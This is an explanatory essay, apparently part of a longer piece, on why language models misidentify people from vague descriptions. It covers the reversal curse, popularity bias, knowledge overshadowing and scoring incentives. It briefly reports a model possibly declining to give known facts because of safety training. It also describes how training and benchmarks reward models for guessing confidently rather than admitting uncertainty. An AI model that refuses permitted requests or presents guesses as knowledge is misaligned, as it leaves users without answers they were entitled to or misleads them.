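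People were the hardest of ten kinds of subject for all three models tested. GPT-5.4 covered only 13.5% of the facts about them, partly because it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it knew facts about these people but declined to give them, perhaps because of safety training. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort, its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, and the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so many of the facts it missed at low effort must have been available to it too.

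### Famous people who are only described

This explanation works well for an obscure scientist or a birthday that appears in one obituary, but badly for famous people. Jerry O'Connell has been in films since the 1980s, and Wikipedia and years of entertainment news cover his work. A model that can describe his career when given his name has learned a good deal about him, yet it may still fail to name him from a description.

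A defender of this explanation could reply that some clues about O'Connell may be obscure even though he is famous. Perhaps thousands of pages mention *Stand by Me* and very few mention the advertisement the asker remembers. Kandpal and colleagues' finding about documents that contain both names supports this reply. A researcher can test the reply by giving the model O'Connell's name and checking whether the clue appears in its output. If the output includes the fact that he was a host of *The Talk*, the model has learned that fact, and a wrong answer to the original question needs another explanation.

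The studies of training frequency can't establish whether a model never learned a fact, because they mostly measure whether it produces the answer. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding separately, and their results suggest that the strongest models have encoded most rare facts.

The storage experiments also didn't test whether a model could recall a name from details, which is what someone with a half-remembered face in mind needs. Zucchet and colleagues always put the person's name before the fact the model had to predict, and Allen-Zhu and Li likewise tested whether a model could supply the details for a given name.

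## Explanation two: the fact was learned in the other direction

Because text usually names a person before describing them, a model may learn a fact well and still be unable to go from the description back to the name. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

### Why learning "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Jerry O'Connell joined *The Talk*", and call the name A and the programme B. If we treat each part as a single token, the model's error on the sentence, which training tries to reduce, is

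loss = −log P(A) − log P(joined | A) − log P(B | A, joined)

The last term falls when the model gives the programme a higher probability after the name. Lowering the first term only makes the name slightly more likely to open a text, because nothing comes before the name. To answer "Who joined *The Talk*?", the model needs a high P(A | B), the probability of the name given the programme. The sum doesn't include this probability, so the sentence doesn't directly train the model to answer the question.

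In principle, the missing probability can be calculated from the others using Bayes' theorem: P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B). But anyone using the theorem to find a name would have to try every possible name and compare the results. A model calculates its next-token probabilities in one pass, and next-token training doesn't force those probabilities to agree with the theorem.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) mathematically analyses a single-layer network, where one weight controls how strongly A raises the probability of B, and a separate weight controls how strongly B raises the probability of A. Training on "A is B" increases the first weight but not the second. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above random guessing, according to the summary of the proof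 by Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reach the same result by a different method. Their one-layer network learns who each woman's husband is, but when asked for Bob's wife, it gives every woman in the data the same score. Real models have many layers, so these proofs show how the failure can arise but don't establish that large models have it.

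### The invented celebrities

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. The researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a small, specialised set of text) on sentences about them. For one group of 30 people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

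When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. Descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word. When the question reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% for giving the name and 0.0% for giving the description.

The models were about as likely to produce a random name as the correct one. In one run with the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name from the same data. Statistical tests across twelve runs with models of four sizes found no difference between the two. Using larger models, different training settings or a dataset more than ten times as big didn't help.

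The models could do the logic, since GPT-4 easily inferred that B is A when the researchers put "A is B" in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with models trained on controlled data. Those models understood inverse relations, and their failures came from the order of the text they were trained on. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

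Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is quite different from pretraining on the web. But Berglund and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Grosse and colleagues, which estimated how much individual training examples influence a pretrained model's output. Examples that stated the fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples that stated it in the opposite order.

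### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the famous child. It named the child in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

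The gap is wider than the difference between these two figures, because the second test used only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first.

Like a half-remembered question, this test pairs an obscure clue with a very famous answer. Cruise's fame didn't make it easy for models to name him when given his mother's name, probably because web pages mention her while describing him, so his name usually comes first.

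Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because they couldn't check GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. To test for this, the researchers asked the same questions of base models from the Llama family, which had no such training. All of these models were much better at naming the parent than the child.

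GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap has probably narrowed. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when they asked direct questions and 74% when they asked reverse ones. Their questions were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. (Models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list.)

### Searching for a name among invented biographies

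Berglund and colleagues started with models already trained on much of the web. Allen-Zhu and Li, in a study that preceded the one on storage, instead trained small models from scratch on the same kind of invented biographies, for 100,000 people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six facts. The models were also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, so that they could learn what kind of answer each question required. The researchers then tested the models on questions about the other half.

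Allen-Zhu and Li call the task inverse search. A typical question gives a birth date and birth city and asks who the person is. The models' accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. Accuracy stayed close to zero with larger models, with five million people and with several differently worded biographies of each person. Yet with five differently worded biographies per person, a model could answer over 96% of questions that gave the name and asked for a fact.

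In one version of the data, every sentence began with the person's full name, so the birth date in the first sentence came before the name in the second. The model still didn't learn the link from date to name, probably because it could predict the second mention of the name by copying the first, without using the date. An article that repeats an actor's name fifty times may therefore give a model little practice at working out the name from the facts.

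The models did learn to find names when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first mention of the name to the second, third or last sentence, so that some facts came before it. The task was no longer a true reversal, since the training text already had the order the question required.

They also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Few readers could do either, but the difference between the two scores is hard to explain unless the model's recall depends on the order in which it learned the text.

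GPT-4 did better at finding the previous verse in the Bible. It wrote down the number of the verse, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. This worked because verse numbers appear both before and after verses in web text, so the model could recall a number from its verse and a verse from its number.

### Training models in both directions

The obvious fix is to train the model on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every document twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. They kept names intact, because a model that has only seen "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" may not be able to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". When a sentence about Cruise's birth is reversed, it starts with his mother's name and ends with his, so the model has to predict "Cruise" from the words before it.

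On invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, the effect depended heavily on how many facts the question gave:

| Facts given | Full name correct, ordinary training | Full name correct, with reversed text |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Four | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Three | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| Birth date only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The birth date had 67,200 possible values, so some people shared one, but a program with perfect records would still name the right person about half the time by picking at random among the people born on each date. Golovneva and colleagues think the model scored zero because it had learned to predict the name from all the facts together. If they are right, someone with only one good clue may not get the name even from a model trained in the right direction.

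With all six facts, the same model gave the full name correctly 99.0% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time, apparently because it had to write the first name before it could produce the last.

Results on real text were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name celebrities given their parents' names. Training with reversed text raised accuracy on the first attempt from 0.9% to 3.6%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 3.9% to 10.4%, compared with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the improvement might be larger in a bigger model.

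Another approach is to hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained this way, got about 80% of questions right when asked in reverse about facts it had learned name first, while Llama got none right. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated why this works in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Two models trained with hidden words scored 86.4% and 45.0% on reverse questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers hid other words but never the names, which shows that the model has to practise predicting the name itself.

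Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two looked no more related than facts that shared only a subject or, in one of the models, facts that had nothing in common. The training seems to have added a second fact, "B is A", without connecting it to the first, although the researchers looked only for simple, linear connections and may have missed others. A developer who wants a model to reverse facts may therefore have to train it to reverse each one.

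Ma and colleagues dispute this. They taught a Llama model with a billion parameters about the marriages of 100 invented couples, stating each marriage in only one direction. When they added statements that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token but only 10% for names of three tokens, and many real names are at least that long.

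Some researchers blame left-to-right text generation. Diffusion language models instead start with hidden tokens and fill them in gradually, in any order. Jeon and colleagues show that a one-layer version can store the link from B to A in a form that doesn't depend on which comes first, so training in one order also helps in the other. However, *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model still failed badly on direct reverse questions, and attributes this partly to one-sided training data and partly to names being split into several tokens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from recent work that letting a model use context on both sides doesn't remove the problem.

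Developers could also use a language model to rewrite documents so that the facts come before the name, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest. Outsiders can't tell whether such rewriting helps explain GPT-5's fairly small gap.

### Do famous people escape the reversal curse?

One objection is that thousands of people have written about a famous actor, and they can't all have started with his name. If the training text contains both orders, a model should learn both directions. Berglund and colleagues accept that this probably hides the reversal curse for many common facts.

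Golovneva and colleagues reply that word and fact frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are extremely common and most are rare. A fact that appears once can appear in only one order. Many facts about famous people are of this kind, including their parents' names.

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) provide recent evidence on both famous and obscure people. They took facts from Wikipedia about actors, tennis players and technology figures, and replaced each person's name with "the subject". Each question describes a person this way and lists four further facts, one of which is about the same person. For example, the description might be that the subject founded the space company Blue Origin, and the correct option that the subject used to run Amazon. The model has to work out that both facts are about Jeff Bezos.

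To make guessing difficult, the researchers used wrong options that describe people of the same sex, field and rough generation. They also checked by hand that each description fits only one person. For comparison, they asked the same questions with the name put back.

The famous group comes from the top 10% of each field by a popularity score based mainly on Wikipedia page views, and the obscure group from the bottom 10% of people with long enough articles. The results for actors were:

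| Actors | Model | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with a description only | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 95.4% | 1.5 |
| Famous | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 0.6 |
| Obscure | GPT-5.4 | 77.6% | 56.9% | 20.6 |
| Obscure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 16.7 |

For the other two fields, the drop was 3 to 6 points for famous people and 6 to 12 points for obscure ones.

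Maharjan and Liu conclude that models depend on names to retrieve facts they have learned, and that making models larger doesn't solve this. Their results for obscure actors fit that conclusion. But for famous actors, removing the name lowered the two strongest models' scores by only about one point, which supports the objection.

Direction doesn't fully explain the drop for obscure people either. A model that isn't given the name must identify the person before it can match the fact, and this extra step adds a chance of error. However, ShadowBench is easier than a half-remembered question because its descriptions are accurate and fit only one person. The model also only has to choose from four options, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

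Models that thought before answering often wrote out the hidden name first. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked out that the founder of Blue Origin is Jeff Bezos before considering the options. It did this partly because the prompt told it to work out whom the question described and included an example of doing so.

To test whether the name mattered, Maharjan and Liu repeated 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, this time telling the model not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The size of the drop suggests that writing the name helped the model reach the other facts, although some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, and the instruction itself may have been a distraction. Accuracy was still well above chance, so the model could often connect two facts about a person without writing down who it was.

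### Which clues come before Jerry O'Connell's name

For O'Connell, the order of the text probably helps with some clues and not others. The word "actor" often comes directly before his name, though it is a weak clue. Entertainment reporters often put a credit before a name, as in "*The Talk* co-host Jerry O'Connell". Articles about the programme normally name it before listing the hosts, and cast lists for *Stand by Me* put the film before its actors. A model has probably had plenty of practice at going from these titles to his name.

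But the asker gives no titles. Few writers would describe O'Connell as one of two men on a talk show with several women before naming him, because they know his name and expect readers to recognise the programme. An article about a casino commercial might well start with the casino, but if the asker's memory of the commercials is false, there may be no text that leads from casinos to him.

The model is therefore most likely to reach the right answer by going from the panel to *The Talk*, and then to its hosts. The second step follows the order of ordinary text, but the first may not, because articles tend to name a programme before they describe its panel. If so, the reversal curse would affect recall of the programme's title more than recall of the actor's name. A user can check this by asking the model who hosted *The Talk* in 2023. If the answer includes O'Connell, the model can recall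 his name from the programme's title, and the original question probably failed at an earlier step.

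## Explanation three: a better-known name wins

When the clues don't lead a model to the right name, it usually gives a name anyway. According to this explanation, a vague description fits several people, and the model names the most familiar one. It may therefore name the wrong person even when it has learned everything it needs about the right one, in the direction the question requires.

Models tend to give familiar names higher probabilities even before processing any clue. This is useful because people who ask about actors mostly ask about well-known ones. But it is hard to tell whether a model is favoring familiar names by a sensible amount or too much.

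### Weighing fame against the clues

Bayes' rule gives the right balance between fame and clues. Suppose that the asker must mean either actor A or actor B. Then

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

where each ratio is the probability that someone thinking of A would give the clue, divided by the probability that someone thinking of B would give it.

Suppose A is famous and, before any clues, 50 times as likely as B to be the person the asker has in mind. The asker gives three vague clues, each of which fits B twice as well as A. Together they favour B by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so A still leads by 50 to 8. Adding one specific clue that fits B 20 times as well as A raises B's score to 8 × 20 = 160, which makes B the better answer.

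| Evidence so far | Score for A | Score for B | Chance that it is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Three vague clues | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| One specific clue added | 50 | 160 | 24% |
| One false clue added | 500 | 160 | 76% |

After the three vague clues, naming A is a reasonable bet. It will be wrong for about one asker in seven, but any other answer would be wrong more often. So low accuracy on obscure people doesn't prove that a model is biased towards famous ones. The bias appears if the model still names A after the specific clue. That could happen because it gives too much weight to A's fame or too little to the clue. For example, if the model treated the specific clue as fitting B only twice as well as A, A would still lead by 50 to 16.

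Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent. In the O'Connell query, the casino commercials and the remark about "games and money" probably come from the same memory. A model that counts them separately will overrate anyone who fits both, such as Drew Carey.

The starting odds are also easy to get wrong. People seldom forget the names of the biggest stars, so someone trying to recall a name is less likely to mean a big star than someone asking an ordinary question is. If people forget B's name five times as often as A's, the starting odds in favour of A are 10 to 1 instead of 50 to 1, and the three vague clues bring them to 10 to 8, which is nearly even. A model that takes its starting odds from how often names appear in text will therefore favour celebrities too much on these questions.

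### What one false memory does

The last row of the table adds a false memory. The asker means B but wrongly recalls a detail that is true of A. If someone thinking of A is ten times as likely to mention that detail as someone thinking of B, A leads again, by 500 to 160. Any ratio above 3.2 would have put A ahead, because B's lead was only 160 to 50. The model could therefore weigh every clue perfectly and still name the wrong person.

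A model can limit the damage by giving less weight to details the asker doubts. If the asker says "maybe", a ratio of 2 might be more appropriate for that detail than 10, and B stays ahead by 160 to 100.

Sometimes the false detail is itself a famous name. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, a 2026 paper on search systems for half-remembered items, gives the example of someone who remembers Tom Hanks in a film when the actor was Bill Paxton. A standard search program then marks down every page that doesn't mention Hanks, which may include the right one. The organisers of the TREC contest consider such errors normal enough to imitate. When Arguello and colleagues had language models write artificial queries for the contest, their instructions allowed one or two plausible but incorrect details.

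A false clue can leave a model worse off than no clue. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. They then retested words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts. The models produced the right English word 11.2% of the time when they tried again without a further clue, but only 4.8% of the time when the researchers added a wrong first letter. A misremembered commercial does the same kind of harm, although this test used ordinary words rather than people's names, and a wrong letter is a cruder error.

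### Changing how famous the wrong answers are

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests whether fame misleads a model by keeping each question and its correct answer the same and changing only the wrong answers. Its test, PopMCQ, was released in August 2026 and has 12,210 questions from four existing sets. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers scored their popularity by Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. They then built six versions of every question, each with four options, and gave them to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

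| Options shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answer and three random wrong ones | 42.5% |
| Right answer and the three most famous wrong ones, all more famous than it | 43.8% |
| Right answer and three wrong ones of high, medium and lower fame, all more famous than it | 42.4% |
| Right answer, the most famous wrong one and two of medium fame | 40.1% |
| Right answer and three less famous wrong ones | 43.3% |
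| "None of the above" (correct) and three wrong names | 14.5% |

The researchers conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong answers, but the accuracy figures barely support this. Making all the wrong options famous didn't lower average accuracy. They suggest that some famous names have so little to do with the question's subject that a model can easily rule them out.

Several of the researchers' more striking figures result largely from the study's design. When all the wrong options were famous, one model chose a popular wrong answer 66% of the time. But every wrong option was more famous than the right one, so any wrong answer was a more famous one. The model got 69% of those questions wrong, and it did just as badly with random options. The researchers also report that 29% of the errors made with famous wrong options disappeared when the same model saw obscure ones. Since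 average accuracy was nearly identical in the two versions, about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong.

The comparison with obscure options may also understate the effect of fame. For some questions, GPT-4o listed too few wrong answers that were less famous than the right one, so the researchers used the random options instead.

Results from stronger models are better evidence of a bias. On 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% with obscure wrong options, 65.1% with random ones and 58.7% with famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6%, 62.8% and 55.4% respectively. Both models therefore scored about nine points lower with famous wrong options than with obscure ones. Both date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller in newer models.

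To check whether the models knew the answers, the researchers had five open models answer the same questions without any options. When a model got a question right, it then picked the correct answer from among famous alternatives only about half the time. There is no matching figure for random alternatives on the same questions, so some of the errors may come from the multiple-choice format, which small models often handle badly.

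In one set of questions where "None of the above" was correct, models chose it only 11% of the time. They chose the most famous name 34% of the time and each of the two obscure names about 27% of the time. Models were somewhat more likely to choose a famous name, but the larger problem was that they chose even obscure names more often than "None of the above."

### Why fame might have this effect

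The PopMCQ paper describes a model's probability for each option as a product of two parts, one that rises with popularity and one that reflects the model's other evidence. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The paper then estimates the popularity part and divides it out. With famous wrong options, this raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%, but in that version the right answer is always the least famous, so any penalty on fame would help. With random options, the gain was 7 points. Even this gain might not carry over to ordinary use, because the right answers in these question sets tend to be obscure.

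The models were also poorly calibrated. They were about as confident in a famous name as in an obscure one, whether or not the name was right, so a user could not have spotted an error from the model's confidence. Warning the models that popular options might be wrong made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 45.5% to 48.3% for Llama 3 8B and fell from 42.0% to 37.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) suggests another mechanism, in which a model's choice depends on both how common each candidate was in pretraining and how strongly the model associates each one with the words of the question. A clue that is true of both people may still favour one of them. For instance, O'Connell and Carey have both hosted game shows, but the pretraining data probably contains far more about Carey doing so, so the clue about games and money would favour him.

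### When a model ignores numbers it can state

Some of the clearest evidence of a bias comes from questions about size. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare two things, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and asked for each number in separate prompts. If the numbers a model gives imply the right order but its comparison is wrong, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

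This happened often. Every model would have made more correct comparisons if it had followed its own numbers. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, did barely better than chance on the comparisons.

Fame is hard to isolate here, because famous things often really are bigger. People have heard of Everest because it is the highest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected comparisons in which the more famous item was the larger one exactly half the time. They balanced three other factors in the same way: which item came first in the question, which one had a name associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numbers gave the right order. They measured the effect of fame as

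risk ratio = accuracy when the larger item is more famous / accuracy when it is less famous

A ratio of 1 would mean fame made no difference. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25, so a model that was right 60% of the time when the better-known name was the right answer would be right only 48% to 55% of the time when it wasn't. The effect appeared in models of all sizes, but the order of the two names mattered more in every model. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

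Larger models made better use of what they knew. At 32 billion parameters, they tended to follow their own numerical estimates when these were accurate or far apart, and to use cues such as fame when the estimates were unreliable. Lehmann and colleagues note that this may be rational. Someone who only vaguely knows two cities' populations can sensibly pick the city they have heard of. The smaller models followed such cues even when their estimates were good, which is a bias in the same sense as in the Bayes example.

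Comparing two rivers is still quite different from identifying an unnamed actor, because the question names both rivers and contains no vague or false clues.

### How common knowledge overshadows a short clue

A model can also go wrong by giving too little weight to the one clue that matters. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat model that was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. The answer fits "very famous" and "machine learning" but not "African". Another model, asked who wrote a particular paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

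The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. To measure it, they trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences in which a common pattern and a rare one shared most of their text. An everyday equivalent is "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing occurs if a model that has read "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Year". Their measure is

*R* = P(common answer | rare clue) / P(common answer | common clue)

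If *R* is 0, the model never gives the common answer when given the rare clue. If *R* is 1, it gives that answer as often as it does when given the common clue, so the rare clue has no effect.

They made the common pattern between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the rare one and found that *R* rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio *P*:

*R* = *α* log(*P* / *P*<sub>c</sub>)

where *α* and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount. Going from 50 to 100 times as frequent does as much harm as going from 2 to 4 times, so a name needn't be vastly more famous to cause trouble.

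*R* also rose as the shared text grew longer relative to the distinctive part. This matters for half-remembered questions, which tend to be long, with one or two useful details among many general ones. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in GPT-4o with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When they told the model in a short question that a dead cat went into the box, it correctly put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When they described the box at greater length, but still said that the cat was dead, the model answered 50%.

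To detect an overshadowed clue, a researcher can delete it. If the model's probabilities hardly change, the clue had little influence, according to *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). Zhang and colleagues use the same comparison to correct the answer. For each possible next token *y*, they calculate

log P(*y* | full question) − log P(*y* | question without the clue)

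and choose the token with the highest result among those the model already considered plausible. This favours answers that the clue made more likely and removes the advantage of answers that were likely anyway. On their own artificial test, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method doesn't change the parameters, so the model must already have stored the information behind the extra correct answers.

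Zhang and colleagues stress that a fact need not be rare to be overshadowed by a more dominant one. Their account therefore fits a well-known actor like O'Connell better than the explanation that the model never learned the facts does.

Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, up to 13 billion parameters. This doesn't directly conflict with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that larger models used their knowledge better, because Zhang and colleagues trained their models on narrow artificial data. Lehmann and colleagues tested broadly trained models on real facts, which is closer to what a chatbot does.

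The same kind of error can occur when the right answer is among the candidates. *Select, Don't Train*, a 2026 study, tested language models on matching names in news text to database entries. The model repeatedly matched "England" to the country when the article meant the national football team, even though the team was one of the candidates.

### The language of the question

Which name is better known depends partly on who is asking. For example, Russians often credit the radio to Alexander Popov, while most other people credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and recorded which claimants each of the 75,896 answers named.

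| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

The most famous claimants, including Newton, Marconi and the Wright brothers, appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language. How often less famous claimants appeared depended much more on the language of the question. The models named Popov in nearly half of their answers in other languages, so they had learned about him, but they were much more likely to name him when asked in Russian.

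Part of this shift is reasonable, because someone who asks in Russian is more likely to have Popov in mind. Asking about a half-remembered Russian actor in Russian may therefore help, although Guey and colleagues didn't test this.

The amount of text about a person doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. When the researchers controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the question's language, the advantage barely shrank. They acknowledge that one article is a crude measure of all the text in a language that a model was trained on.

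Mentioning a less famous person in the question also helped. Answers presented a single claimant as the undisputed inventor 11.2% of the time when the question named no one and 3.1% of the time when it named two claimants.

### An early case: guessing who wrote a text

An older anecdote shows that chat models could differ in whether they favored better-known names. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes people giving early chat models unsigned comments and asking who wrote them. For Gwern's own writing, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT listed what Gwern calls "famous ML people", such as Ilya Sutskever, Daphne Koller and Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like Gwern. Claude, given one of Gwern's comments, firmly identified Gwern as the author.

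Gwern calls the ChatGPT result "mode collapse", meaning that post-training had narrowed the model's answers to a few stock choices. Claude had also been through post-training and still gave the right name, so post-training in general can't be the cause, though the particular methods used on GPT-4 might be. The story covers only a few comments and models that developers have long since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

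### When there is no single right answer

One reply to this explanation is that some of these questions have no single right answer, so a famous name isn't necessarily an error. Guey and colleagues make this point about the disputes in their own study, which they say are not trivia with hidden correct answers. Crediting Marconi with inventing the radio is defensible. It misleads the user only if the model presents the matter as settled, and just 4.6% of all the answers did so.

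The reply is weaker for half-remembered people. Whoever wrote the O'Connell query had one man in mind, so any other name is wrong, however well it fits. But if the description doesn't contain enough to identify him, a wrong name is partly due to the question. Drew Carey would have been a fair guess if the asker had mentioned only an actor in commercials about games and money. The asker also mentioned the talk-show panel, though, so a model that names Carey has either given that clue too little weight or failed to work out which programme it refers to.

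## Explanation four: the model guesses instead of admitting ignorance

The first three explanations cover why a model fails to produce the right name, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". The fourth explanation is that developers train and compare models in ways that reward guessing, usually without intending to.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student unsure of an exam answer. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, the student should always write something, because an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

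The researchers checked how ten popular benchmarks score a model that abstains. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a fair reply with some invented facts.

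Which model looks better can depend on the marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the others, show the score per 100 questions with one or three points deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
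| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the other model ahead.

Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboards based on accuracy give developers a reason to build models that guess. Many developers also reward only accuracy in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training based on scores for a model's replies. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. According to *KARL* (2026), such training tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

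### What a penalty changes

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The model therefore does best by answering when its confidence is above *t* and abstaining when it is below.

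For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which must be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67% rather than 75%.) A model that is 60% sure of a name would lose 0.6 points on average by giving it, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

| Confidence target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
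|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This corresponds to *t* = 0.5, so it rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a collection of documents, uses a stricter penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

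Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies from user to user. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target openly, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A model can adjust to a stated target, but if the target is unstated, models that often abstain will score higher on some tests and models that often guess will score higher on others. They also want mainstream benchmarks to include the target in their instructions, because a few hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

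A confidence target gives only limited protection against false memories. In the earlier example with actors A and B, one clue was false, so even a model that weighed everything correctly was 76% sure of the wrong man. It would name him even with a target of 75%.

### How much of the guessing comes from scoring

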